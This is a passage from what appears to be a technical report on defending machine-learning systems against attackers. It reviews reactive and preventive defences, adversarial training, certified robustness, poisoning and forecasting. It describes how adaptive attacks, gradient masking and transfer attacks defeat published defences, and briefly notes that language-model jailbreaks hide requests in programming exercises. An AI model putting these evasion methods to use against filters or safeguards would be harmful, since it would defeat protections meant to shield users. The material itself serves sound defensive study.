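Plaut and colleagues multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round and require the total risk to approach that of a human mentor. They prove that a learner that consults the mentor more and more rarely is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Such a learner can succeed if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn and an action that is safe for one input is nearly as safe for similar inputs. Attackers tend to undermine the second condition. For example, someone who disguises malware as a harmless app tries to make the defender measure the two as similar, even though they need opposite responses.

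Reacting also works well only if attackers reuse routes. If 100 attacks each use a different route, the reactive defender is always too late. The theorem still holds, but only because the best fixed division of the budget does badly too. With 100 equal routes, the attackers' costs for the whole series add up to one budget. For language models, whether attackers reuse routes depends largely on what counts as a route. Every jailbreak may have new wording, but many hide the request in a programming exercise, and a defender can learn to block that route.

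The last premise is that the defender can move its budget freely. A manager can often reassign staff within a day, but work on a learned component is harder to redirect. A thousand labelled examples of image spam are of little use against reworded text, and retraining the filter costs about the same whether the change is large or small. Because the rule calls for a change after every attack, a company would have to save up changes and apply them together, which lengthens each round. The defender does gain in one way, since a filter that has learned to recognise image spam may keep much of that ability after the engineers move on, whereas in the model a route loses its protection as soon as its funding stops. But retraining for one route can also weaken another, as happened with some of the guardrail repairs, and the model leaves this effect out.

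The rule gives an attack from three years ago the same weight as one from yesterday, so it responds slowly to drift, such as when spammers switch to B after a long series of attacks on A. Barth and colleagues report that a variant of their result holds against a planner who may change the division a fixed number of times. They advise considering all past attacks but discounting older ones exponentially.

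### When waiting is the rational choice

Barth and colleagues compare a purely reactive defender with a planner, but most organisations can do some of both. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) ask how much protection a defender should buy at the start if it can buy more later.

The defender in the model faces 25 possible attacks and can block each one by paying for a countermeasure. The defender knows what the countermeasures cost but has only estimates of what each attack would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs, uses the cheapest attack that is still open, and stops when none is profitable. The uncertainty, σ, determines how far the true costs differ from the estimates. When σ is high, the defender may block the three attacks that seem cheapest and then find that a different one was cheaper.

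When British banks replaced signatures with PINs for card payments, fraud in shops declined, as they had expected. But criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the physical card faster than the banks had foreseen, and losses from those purchases rose much higher than forecast.

The table gives the best strategy at four levels of uncertainty, for an asset worth $1 million and a loss of $25,000 per successful attack. The return is the net benefit of security spending as a percentage of that spending.

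| | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One chance to invest** | | | | |
| Defences bought | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Return on spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | – | – |
| **Repeated chances** | | | | |
| Defences bought at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Return on spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

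Without uncertainty, the defender blocks the 11 cheapest attacks and nobody attacks. With moderate uncertainty, a defender with only one chance to invest buys an extra defence as insurance. A defender who can invest again later buys three fewer at the start and lets the attacker reveal which remaining weaknesses matter. This defender suffers more attacks but wastes less money, so the return rises from 31 to 53 percent. When uncertainty is high, a defender with a single chance does best to buy nothing, because any guess about where to invest is so likely to be wrong, but a defender who can react later still benefits from buying some protection at the start.

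Waiting is therefore rational in this model even when the defender knows about a threat and could block it. But the defender never relies on waiting alone, and still buys three defences in advance at the highest level of uncertainty. Böhme and Moore also find that large upfront costs raise the best initial investment when uncertainty is moderate. This applies to learned components if collecting data and building a training process cost far more than each later update.

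The conclusion depends on two of the assumptions that hold less well for learned systems. The model assumes that a successful attack always costs the defender 2.5 percent of the asset's value and shows which weakness to fix. It also counts only the defender's own losses. A company that sells a chatbot may find it cheaper to wait for attacks while its customers or strangers suffer the harm. Böhme and Moore acknowledge that public policy may have to correct for this.

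### Defenders whose model of the game is wrong

In both models, the defender learns exactly what the attacker did. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a defender who sees only alerts, some of them false, and whose beliefs about the system may also be wrong. It cites the NotPetya malware of 2017, which was built to destroy. Researchers at first mistook it for ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Many organisations responded to it as ransomware, and this delayed an effective response.

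In the main version of the game, an attacker tries to take over a company's servers one at a time. At each step, the defender can wait or restore the servers. Restoring them removes the attacker but interrupts service. The defender has a list of candidate models of the situation, which may not include the true one. The models may differ in how often attacks succeed, how many ordinary users are connected, or how many moves ahead the attacker plans.

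In this method, called Conjectural Online Learning, the defender updates the probability of every candidate after each observation, multiplying it by the probability of the observation under that candidate and rescaling the results so they sum to one. The defender then picks a candidate at random according to these probabilities, simulates a few moves ahead as if it were true, and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Planning further ahead improves the guarantee on the result, provided the candidate predicts those moves correctly, but the computation grows exponentially.

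Hammar and colleagues prove that the probabilities eventually concentrate on the candidate models that best fit the observations. If the true model is missing from the list, the defender settles on the candidate that best predicts the alerts, which may still lead to poor actions. The proof for beliefs about the system also requires that the system stop changing.

In simulations with two candidate models, the defender needed 5 steps to identify how far ahead the attacker was planning and 18 to identify the number of connected users. The method took longer to settle with more candidates, from about 7 minutes with two possible planning horizons to 137 minutes with eight. When the number of users changed at every step, the probabilities the defender assigned to the candidates never settled. Larger errors in its beliefs made the defender perform worse, so a wrong model did harm for as long as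 the defender held it.

The researchers also compared the learning method with Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system, on a virtual copy of a network with 64 servers. Until step 50, the attacker's traffic was three times as likely as a legitimate user's to set off a medium-priority alert, and after that a legitimate user's was three times as likely. Blocking everything that set off such an alert was therefore sensible at first and harmful later. One version of Snort blocked traffic with high-priority alerts and another blocked traffic with medium-priority alerts. The learning method and the high-priority version blocked the least legitimate traffic, while the learning method and the medium-priority version blocked the most attacks.

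This test was easier than the theory might suggest. The defender's list contained only two candidates, which were exactly the conditions before and after the change, so the right answer was always on the list. The attacker also attacked at every step and never adapted. A defender of a chatbot would have to write the list without knowing what the next kind of attack will look like. Some attacks would also produce the same alerts as ordinary traffic under every candidate, so the defender's probabilities for the candidates would not change, however long it watched.

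## Preventive measures: countermeasures against assumed attacks

A preventive measure needs no record of past attacks, so it can protect a system from its first day in use, but the designer has to decide in advance which attacks it should stop. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into five steps: understanding the weaknesses of the learning method, writing a threat model, identifying vulnerabilities and routes of attack, designing countermeasures, and evaluating the result. A gap in the threat model affects every later step. For example, if nobody lists text inside images as a route of attack, nobody will design a countermeasure against it or include it in the final tests.

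### Training against the worst permitted change

Biggio and Roli trace adversarial training, in which a model learns from simulated attacks, to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues repeatedly retrained a classifier on such attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the aim as a minimax problem:

min over w of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of loss(w, x + δ, y) ]

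Here w stands for the model's parameters, δ for a change to the input x, and S for the set of permitted changes. For each example, an imagined attacker picks the change in S that causes the largest loss. The designer then looks for the parameters that give the lowest loss under those changes. If the loss on an example is small even after the worst change in S, no change in S can fool the model on that example, including changes nobody has thought of.

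For a linear filter, simple arithmetic gives the worst change. Suppose the company's spam filter computes

score = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃

and treats a message as spam if the score is above zero. The three features might measure how much the message talks about money, how much it resembles office mail, and how many links it contains. Suppose also that a spammer can change each feature by up to e = 0.1. The spammer does best by lowering x₁, raising x₂ and lowering x₃, which reduces the score by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. In general, the largest possible drop is e times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 3.5. A spam message with a score of 0.3 can therefore get through after suitable changes, while one with a score of 0.4 cannot.

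The engineers can use this to train against the worst case without searching for it. Before computing the loss on a spam message, they subtract e times the sum of the absolute weights from its score. Halving all the weights would not help, because it would halve the scores as well as the drop. Training therefore has to find weights that give spam a high score relative to the sum of the absolute weights. This tends to favour a filter that relies on a few very informative features over one that spreads its weight across many weaker ones.

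### Regularisation as a defence

Engineers routinely add a penalty for large weights to the training loss, a technique called regularisation, to prevent overfitting. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that for a common type of linear classifier this is equivalent to preparing for an attack. Their attacker has a total budget of change, c, to divide among all the training examples. The worst total loss the attacker can cause is

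Σ loss(xᵢ, yᵢ) + c · ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is a measure of the size of the weights. The second term is an ordinary regularisation penalty.

The proof depends on the shape of the support vector machine's loss, which is zero for examples safely on the correct side of the boundary. For all others, the loss rises by one unit for every unit the score moves in the wrong direction. Xu and colleagues assume that no linear boundary classifies all the training examples correctly, so at least one example is always on the wrong side. The attacker can use the whole budget on that example and raise the total loss by c · ‖w‖. Dividing the budget among several examples cannot do more damage, because each unit of change raises the loss by at most ‖w‖.

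The norm used in ‖w‖ depends on how the budget limits changes to the features. If the budget limits the largest change to any feature, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the spam example. If it limits the sum of the absolute changes, the penalty is the largest absolute weight. Biggio and Roli conclude that choosing a regularisation penalty amounts to assuming a particular kind of attack.

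Suppose a spammer can make changes that total 0.3, in any combination. Against a filter with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, the best attack puts the whole change into the first feature and lowers the score by 0.6. Against a filter with three weights of about 1.17, the same spammer can lower the score by only 0.35. The two filters have the same sum of absolute weights, so both filters' scores fall by 0.35 when each feature can change by 0.1. Even weights protect against someone who makes a few large changes, such as a spammer who replaces a handful of words. Biggio and Roli report that penalties chosen on this basis clearly outperformed earlier rules of thumb in spam filtering and malware detection.

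The equivalence holds for a weaker attacker than most spammers. If the changes to 10,000 training messages can add up to at most 0.1, the attacker can raise the total loss by at most 0.35. If every message can change by 0.1, the total loss can rise by up to 3,500. Xu and colleagues reasonably consider the second assumption too pessimistic for random disturbances, but a spammer can alter every message. Ordinary regularisation therefore gives some protection against attack, but much less than full adversarial training with the same limit per message.

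### Adversarial training for neural networks

No simple formula gives the worst change for a neural network, so engineers must search for it. The usual search computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, changes the image in the direction that raises the loss, moves any pixel that exceeds the limit back within it, and repeats. The network then trains on the altered image with its correct label.

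Such a search may miss the worst change. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images with very similar losses, and none found an exceptionally damaging change. They conjectured that a network trained against this search would also withstand any other attack that uses the same kind of information. The conjecture has held up fairly well but remains unproven.

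"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that its best network for handwritten digits was right 89 percent of the time under the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 46 percent. The paper also found that a network needs to be much larger to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images, because the boundary between classes has to curve around every altered version of each example that the attacker is allowed to make.

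### Randomised smoothing

A certificate of robustness does not depend on a search for attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to get one for almost any classifier. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

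Suppose there are two classes and the classifier gives answer A for a share p_A of all possible noisy copies, where p_A is more than half. The most common answer then stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

R = σ · z(p_A)

where z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. The length of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, z is 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

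The proof is based on the worst case. Of all classifiers that would give answer A for 90 percent of the noisy copies, the one that a given change would damage most has a flat boundary at right angles to that change. The boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the original image. A change of length 0.5 moves the image one standard deviation closer, leaving 0.28, so the classifier still answers A for 61 percent of the noisy copies. At a length of 0.64, the image reaches the boundary and the share falls to 50 percent. The real classifier may have a far more complicated boundary, but it cannot do worse than this one, so the guarantee holds without any knowledge of how the network works inside.

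In practice p_A is unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This leaves at most a 0.1 percent chance that a certificate is wrong. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. The number of copies also limits the certifiable radius to about 3.8σ, even if the model assigns every copy the same class.

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the images harder to classify. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier classified 67 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, and 49 percent of all the photographs correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, it classified only 44 percent correctly, and 12 percent correctly with a certified radius of at least 3.

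Predicting without a certificate needs far fewer copies, but the system withholds its answer when the vote is too close. It did so on 12 percent of ordinary images with 100 copies and on 1 percent with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can cause close votes with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius. If people review the withheld cases, the attacker can overload them without breaking any guarantee.

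### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is right. If a smoothed filter mistakes a phishing page for a real bank's, it may certify that mistake with a large radius. Cohen and colleagues needed labeled test images to report how many certified answers were correct, and a company has no such labels for the messages that arrive today.

The certificate also covers only changes of limited total length. Cohen and colleagues prove that their radius is the largest possible given p_A alone, because for any longer change, some classifier with the same p_A would give a different answer. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 pixel values, so changing each by 4/255 of the brightness range produces a change of length about 6.1, almost ten times the radius of 0.64 in the example. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly over the photograph,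 alters each value by less than half of one brightness step out of 255. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes that people cannot see.

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes work that replaces the normal distribution with other kinds of noise to cover other kinds of change. The noise can, for example, be stronger in some directions than in others, so that the certificate allows larger changes in those directions. The designer still has to choose the shape of the noise in advance. Rotating a photograph slightly or putting a sticker on a road sign can change many pixel values by large amounts, so a certificate for small changes to pixel values provides no assurance about either.

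### Certificates against poisoning

Biggio and Roli describe two preventive approaches to poisoning, both of which treat planted examples as outliers. Data sanitisation removes suspicious examples before training. Robust statistics limits how much any single example can influence the result. For example, if 99 emails contain 10 links each and one contains 1,000, the average is 19.9 links but the median is still 10. Biggio and Roli argue that planted examples must differ from the rest of the data to have any effect. This is true, but the difference can be hard to find, as with the harmless, correctly labelled programs in the malware tests by Yang, Lie and Papernot.

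Defenders can obtain a certificate against poisoning without finding the planted examples. Suppose the company divides its training emails into 101 groups by a fixed rule that looks only at each email's own content. It trains one filter on each group, always by the same procedure, and classifies new messages by majority vote. Each planted email falls into only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If a message receives 70 votes for spam and 31 against, 19 planted emails could have added at most 19 of the spam votes. The other 51 are still a majority, so the message would have counted as spam without the planted emails, but 20 planted emails might have changed the result.

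The drawback of this protection is that each filter trains on only about 1 percent of the data. Even a unanimous vote among 101 filters is safe against no more than 50 planted emails, while 100 planted programs were enough for an attack to succeed in the malware tests. Using 1,001 groups raises the limit to 500, but each filter then trains on a tenth as much data and will probably make more mistakes. As with smoothing, the certificate shows only that the planted emails did not decide the vote, so the classification may still be wrong.

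### The cost in ordinary accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table gives figures for leading models on three collections of photographs. The first two rows come from the leaderboard as of April 2026. The third row and the last column come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones.

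| Photographs | Largest change per pixel value | Robust model, no attack | Robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen from 46 percent in 2017 to about 74 percent. The leading model still makes nearly 13 times as many errors on unaltered photographs as the best ordinary model. The loss of accuracy is much larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten.

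Part of the gap exists because robust models often use different network designs from the best ordinary ones. When Bunzel compared only models with the same design, the robust ones were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on ordinary photographs for CIFAR-10, 14.0 for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 for ImageNet. These averages include older models, and newer ones tend to lose less accuracy. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, robust models from 2019 averaged 62.6 percent accuracy and those from 2024 averaged 77.4 percent.

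The leaders also use far more resources than most companies would devote to a classifier. The top CIFAR-10 model trained on 300 million artificial images. For a small network trained with a well-known defensive method on CIFAR-100, *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports 54.1 percent accuracy on ordinary photographs and 25.2 percent under attack. Bunzel reports 72.9 percent on ordinary photographs for the same network after ordinary training. The defence therefore lowered accuracy by almost 19 points, and the network still misclassified about three in four attacked photographs.

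More computing power may not close the gap entirely. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the top CIFAR-10 model, projected that accuracy would level off as models and datasets grew. People also often misjudged the altered photographs that this model got wrong. Some permitted changes had apparently altered what the picture showed, making the original label an unfair standard. The assumed class of attacks can therefore be too broad in this respect and still omit rotations and stickers.

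Whether the robust model is the better choice depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an unprotected CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 99.5 percent of ordinary photographs and no attacked ones, while the robust model has the accuracy in the table. The robust model then makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 7 percent of all inputs are attacks. If an error on an attacked photograph does 100 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.08 percent, or one input in 1,270. A defender who doesn't know the attack rate therefore can't tell which model is the better choice.

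### When the attack is outside the assumed class

Protection against one kind of change often does little against another. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* lists this among the main limitations of adversarial training, along with its loss of accuracy and its difficulty with large models. For example, a linear filter with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and one with three even weights of 1.17 are equally good against a spammer who changes every feature slightly, but a spammer who makes one large change can do almost twice as much damage to the first filter as to the second.

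*Auto-ART* (2026) measures this effect across ten models and reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points. This appears to be the accuracy lost when the attacker can choose among several ways of measuring the size of a change to the input. The figure is only a rough guide. *Auto-ART* describes the models as the top of the RobustBench table in March 2026, but at least five scored between 63 and 67 percent under attack, well below the actual leaders.

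Defenders can train against several kinds of change at once, but they will still miss some. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes a cycle in which researchers train models against one attack, others devise a different one, and the attacker needs only one undefended route. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) proposes updating a robust model as new kinds of attack appear. This seems sensible, but it makes the defence partly reactive, so, like other reactive measures, it leaves a delay between noticing an attack and deploying the repair.

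Biggio and Roli point out that no learning method can distinguish an altered input from a genuine one if both have the same features. The remedy is to add features that are harder to fake, such as the sender's history.

### When the data have drifted

Robust training protects against small amounts of drift. Xu and colleagues treat new messages as altered copies of the training messages. If the alterations add up to no more than c, the total loss on the new messages is at most the total loss on the training messages plus c · ‖w‖. This bound holds whether an attacker or chance caused the changes. But it becomes useless when c is large, as it would be if the training messages were in English and the new ones in Swahili.

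Certificates from randomised smoothing remain valid when the data changes, because the theorem does not depend on the training examples. However, the change may affect how often the certified answer is right. If fraudsters start to copy a bank's wording, the filter may certify their messages as genuine, along with every slightly different version. Certified accuracy on last year's test data is therefore only an estimate of this year's, just like ordinary accuracy. Bunzel similarly warns that AutoAttack scores may not reflect how a model performs on corrupted images or after a shift in the data.

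Hardening a model can also make it slower to adapt. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of an antivirus program. Its developer can supervise training carefully and harden the program against deception, but this prevents the program from using some patterns that would help it recognise new malware. The hardened program may be better at stopping disguised versions of old malware but miss more new malware.

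### When the tests were too weak

Adversarial training has a better record than most defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* summarises three reviews in which researchers used adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the specific defence being tested. In the first, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined. In the second, from 2018, researchers found that seven of nine defences at a leading conference only appeared to be robust, and got past all seven. In the third, researchers broke all 13 defences they examined, which dated from 2018 to 2020. Altogether, 30 of 32 defences failed. This is a good reason to distrust any result that lacks an adaptive attack, although the reviewers chose which defences to test, so the failure rate may not hold for all published defences.

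Many of these defences worked by gradient masking. Standard attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how the loss responds to small changes in the input. A defence can make the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or a step with abrupt jumps, without moving the boundary between classes further from the original images. The attack then fails, although small changes to the input can still cause misclassification. Biggio and Roli note that an attacker can find these changes by training a substitute model with usable gradients and transferring the attack to the defended model.

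Adaptive attacks have also weakened "Ensemble everything everywhere", a recent defence that combines a network's predictions at several image resolutions and adds noise. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that these attacks cut its accuracy from 62 to 11 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 14 percent on CIFAR-100. An earlier version of their evaluation had a bug that allowed image changes ten times larger than the defence was supposed to withstand.

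In *DRIFT* (2025), the accuracy of defences that compress or randomly transform an image before classifying it fell almost to zero under adaptive attack, while adversarially trained models kept part of their robustness. *DRIFT* also proposes a new defence, which was about 59 percent accurate under the paper's own adaptive version of AutoAttack. That is a strong result, but the inventors ran the test themselves, and outside researchers have often found stronger attacks than a defence's inventors did.

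Not every defence of this type fails. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested systems that compress and reconstruct an image to try to remove an attacker's changes. One failed under adaptive attack. Another, which reconstructs realistic detail, lost only a little accuracy. Attacks that used its true gradients were among the most effective against it, so its robustness did not come simply from hiding them.

Defences against attackers who see only a model's scores have had less scrutiny. Some adjust the scores to mislead attackers who probe the model. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) shows that an attacker who knows about the adjustment can bypass even recent versions, and finds that researchers have seldom tried such adaptive attacks. Yang and colleagues used attacks designed on substitute models to show that secrecy is also weak protection in malware detection.

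Even the leaderboard figures depend on the attack. Bunzel names a MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.3 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench had already lowered that score to 73.1 percent because of a stronger attack, and the model ranked second on the April leaderboard as a result. RobustBench lowered another MeanSparse model's CIFAR-100 score from 44.8 to 42.3 percent for the same reason. The ImageNet figure in the table is also for a MeanSparse model, so it may be a little too high.

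### When real attackers behave differently

Most certificates and benchmark scores concern small changes to every pixel, but the attackers whom Apruzzese and colleagues observed mostly cropped, masked or blurred their phishing pages. Moving black text on a white page by one pixel turns some pixels from black to white, which far exceeds a limit of 8/255. A classifier could therefore have the best score on RobustBench and still have no proven protection against the tricks these attackers used most.

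Some researchers have tried to derive attackers' behaviour from game theory instead of assuming a limit on the size of changes. The defender and the attacker each have a goal, and the designer calculates how each would respond to the other. Biggio and Roli doubt that this describes real attackers well, because many of these models assume that both sides know everything about the game, whereas real attacks have no fixed rules and attackers may have aims other than those assumed. Biggio and Roli call the remaining danger "unknown unknowns", inputs so different from the training data that no model of the attacker included them. They recommend methods that detect such inputs and ask a person to decide.

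### Why a stated assumption is still useful

Defenders of preventive measures can reply that every defence makes assumptions, and that theirs are at least written down. A proven bound also covers every attack within the assumed class, whether or not anyone has seen it. If a certificate shows that replacing up to five words in a message cannot change the verdict, this holds whether the replacements come from a spammer, a new language model or a method not yet invented. A filter that learned from reported spam has no comparable guarantee, even for close variants of the reported messages.

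Stating an assumption about attacks also lets engineers check it against experience. Suppose they assume that attackers change at most five words of an earlier spam message. If employees report 200 altered messages and 180 of them fall within that limit, the assumption covers 90 percent of the reported attacks, and engineers can examine the other 20 to see where it is too narrow. The true share may be lower, because the estimate leaves out spam that nobody noticed.

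Sometimes the designer can make an assumption true. A filter that reads only text cannot detect text in pictures, but the company can refuse image attachments from unknown senders. Limits outside the model, which restrict what a system can do regardless of the model's output, work on the same principle.

The reply is strongest for certificates. The assumption behind adversarial training is just as clear, but the worst case used in training comes from a search, and a better search may find something worse. Adversarial training copes with larger changes than a certificate does and loses less accuracy, so a defender often has to choose between a proven bound on very small changes and a well-tested but unproven defence against somewhat larger ones.

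## Predictive measures: forecasting attacks and failures

Preventive measures guard against a whole class of attacks all the time, while a forecast lets a defender concentrate on a particular case, as the company did when it prepared its spam filter for tax-refund fraud in April. A defender can forecast the attacker's next move or the system's next failure, which may occur without any attacker. An attacker who learns of a forecast can change plans, but a model's mistakes stay the same whether or not anyone has predicted them.

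### How spam will change

Colbaugh and Glass developed the method known as predictive defence and, with Bauer, tested whether spam changes predictably. In *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012), they collected about 128,000 emails from 1999 to 2006, described each one by the frequencies of more than 250,000 words, and compressed these frequencies into 20 weighted sums. Between January 2001 and July 2003, the average spam message moved closer to the average legitimate message almost every quarter, while legitimate mail hardly changed. They plot this trend for one of the 20 sums and report that the others behaved similarly.

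The defence assumes that spammers will keep disguising their messages as ordinary mail. Engineers use the formula given earlier to find the filter weights that work best against the most damaging change an imagined attacker would make. They collect old spam and legitimate mail, then solve for the change and the weights together. The compression keeps this manageable because the imagined attacker chooses 20 numbers rather than from all possible wordings. It also makes the attacker less realistic, since some combinations of the 20 numbers may not match any email a person could write. The formula even adds the same change to legitimate messages, which spammers cannot alter.

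Colbaugh and colleagues trained the filter once, on the 1,000 oldest spam and 1,000 oldest legitimate messages, and tested it on mail from the next four years. Its accuracy hardly fell, while a standard filter trained on the same messages became much less accurate. This is good evidence that the method copes with the drift that occurred over those years. But the spam was years older than the filter, so no spammer had been trying to evade it.

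A smaller experiment simulated an attacker who does react. The most damaging change cut the accuracy of a finished filter that used all 20 numbers from 98.4 to 66.1 percent. The researchers then built two filters, each using ten of the numbers picked at random, and switched between them unpredictably. The pair was slightly less accurate on ordinary mail, at 96.2 percent, but was still 86.8 percent accurate under attack, so being hard to predict helped the defender more than the extra information did.

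### When an attack will come

Predictive defence is a preventive measure by this report's definitions, but the same paper also contains a forecast in the strict sense. A denial-of-service attack floods a website with traffic until it stops working, and politically motivated attackers often discuss their plans in public. Colbaugh and colleagues measured how many blog posts mentioned phrases connected with attacks, how fast that number grew, and how far the talk had spread across separate communities of blogs and among the best-connected blogs. They tested the method on 20 events: seven attacks, six natural disruptions such as earthquakes, and seven periods when people talked about attacks that never succeeded.

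The method classified all 20 events correctly using posts made at least one week before each attack, and was 95 percent accurate using posts made at least two weeks before. The spread among communities was the most useful signal.

Twenty events are too few to establish the method's false-alarm rate in regular use. Even if that rate were 20 percent, the method would have about a 5 percent chance of raising no false alarms on the 13 events that involved no attack. The researchers also knew when each attack had happened and chose the posts accordingly, while a defender would have to run the method every week on whatever people were discussing. The targets were websites rather than learned components, but public talk about a new jailbreak could give a chatbot's developer a similar warning.

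### Malware that does not exist yet

Defenders can also act on a forecast by training a detector on attacks they expect to see. *Phantomware* (2026) does this for malware families, which are groups of programs that do the same harm with different code. Small families are hard to detect because they provide few samples to train on. *Phantomware* generates new variants only as numerical representations, the form in which the detector receives a program after processing. This avoids having to check that each variant still works as malware, which is necessary when defenders write actual programs that evade the detector and retrain on them. The aim is to extend what the detector recognizes as a family to cover representations that future members may plausibly have.

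Skipping the check saves a lot of work, but a generated point may then not correspond to any program that runs. *Phantomware* also warns that generated samples tend to cluster near the detector's existing boundary and leave other difficult regions uncovered. A defender could test such a forecast by generating variants from the samples available in January and comparing them with the family's new members in July. Without such a comparison, training on generated variants is hard to distinguish from ordinary adversarial training.

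### When attackers react to the forecast

*Prediction in Cyber Security* (Roque, 2018) calls it "adversarial invalidation" when an opponent counteracts a method and makes it less useful. Malware writers may change their next version because they believe someone has detected the current one, or just as a precaution. Opponents may also try to mislead defenders. A criminal who knows that a company watches for newly registered web addresses can register a few that resemble the tax office's, but send fake parcel notices instead.

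Suppose the company can give extra scrutiny to messages about refunds or to messages about parcels. Putting all the extra scrutiny on one theme stops 80 percent of a fraud campaign on that theme and 20 percent of a campaign on the other. Dividing it evenly stops 50 percent of either. A forecast that picks the right theme 70 percent of the time will stop 62 percent of the fraud on average. But if the criminals find out which theme the company has chosen and always use the other one, the company stops only 20 percent, less than the 50 percent it would have stopped by dividing its scrutiny evenly without a forecast.

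How quickly attackers find out about a new precaution depends on what they can observe. The malware developers described in *Trident*, who test drafts against public detection services, would notice it almost at once. Forecasts last longer when they concern something attackers cannot easily change. Criminals can rewrite a message in minutes, but they cannot control when people expect a tax refund, so forecasting the month is safer than forecasting the wording. The defender can also act less predictably, as in the experiment with two alternating filters. If the company tossed a coin every morning to choose a theme, it would stop half the fraud on average, whatever the criminals did.

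Roque adds that attackers forecast too and face the same uncertainty. A criminal planning April's campaign has to guess what the filter will block, and may guess wrong.

### Assessors

An assessor forecasts whether a model will succeed on a particular input. It learns from the model's past test inputs, each labelled with whether the model got it right. According to Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, an assessor can work before the model has produced any output, and an outside auditor can build one without the model's developer. A system can send an input to a person or a safer program as soon as the assessor predicts a mistake.

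The usual measure of an assessor's accuracy is the Brier score,

BS = (1/n) · Σ (aᵢ − vᵢ)²

where aᵢ is the predicted chance of success on input i, and vᵢ is 1 if the model succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower is better. For a model that is right 75 percent of the time, an assessor that always answers "75 percent" scores 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75², or about 0.19, although it says nothing about which inputs are risky. A Brier score therefore means little until someone compares it with this baseline.

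A defender mostly wants to know how much work the model can safely do. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) measures the share of inputs that a system can accept while keeping the error rate among them below a chosen limit. Suppose the model answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. With a limit of 20 percent, an assessor that perfectly predicted which answers would be right could accept 93 questions, including 18 that the model gets wrong. With a limit of 10 percent, it could accept 83. An assessor that accepted questions at random would leave the error rate at about 25 percent however many it turned away, so it could not reliably meet either limit.

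Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 41 language models on exam questions in many subjects. For each model, they trained 12 simple assessors to predict from the question's text alone whether the model would answer correctly. Most assessors were barely better than chance. The best rated a question the model got right above one it got wrong about 70 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. When the error rate on accepted questions was limited to 20 percent, the best pairs of model and assessor could accept a good share of the questions. But the most accurate model was already right 75 percent of the time, so its assessor only had to reduce the error rate from 25 to 20 percent. The share accepted dropped sharply at a limit of 10 percent, and was close to zero for every pair at limits stricter than 5 percent.

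The assessors did worse on unfamiliar questions. When the researchers moved them from the exam questions to a collection of reasoning problems, the accepted shares fell and different pairs did best. A company that chooses an assessor by its results on last year's inputs may therefore choose the wrong one for this year's.

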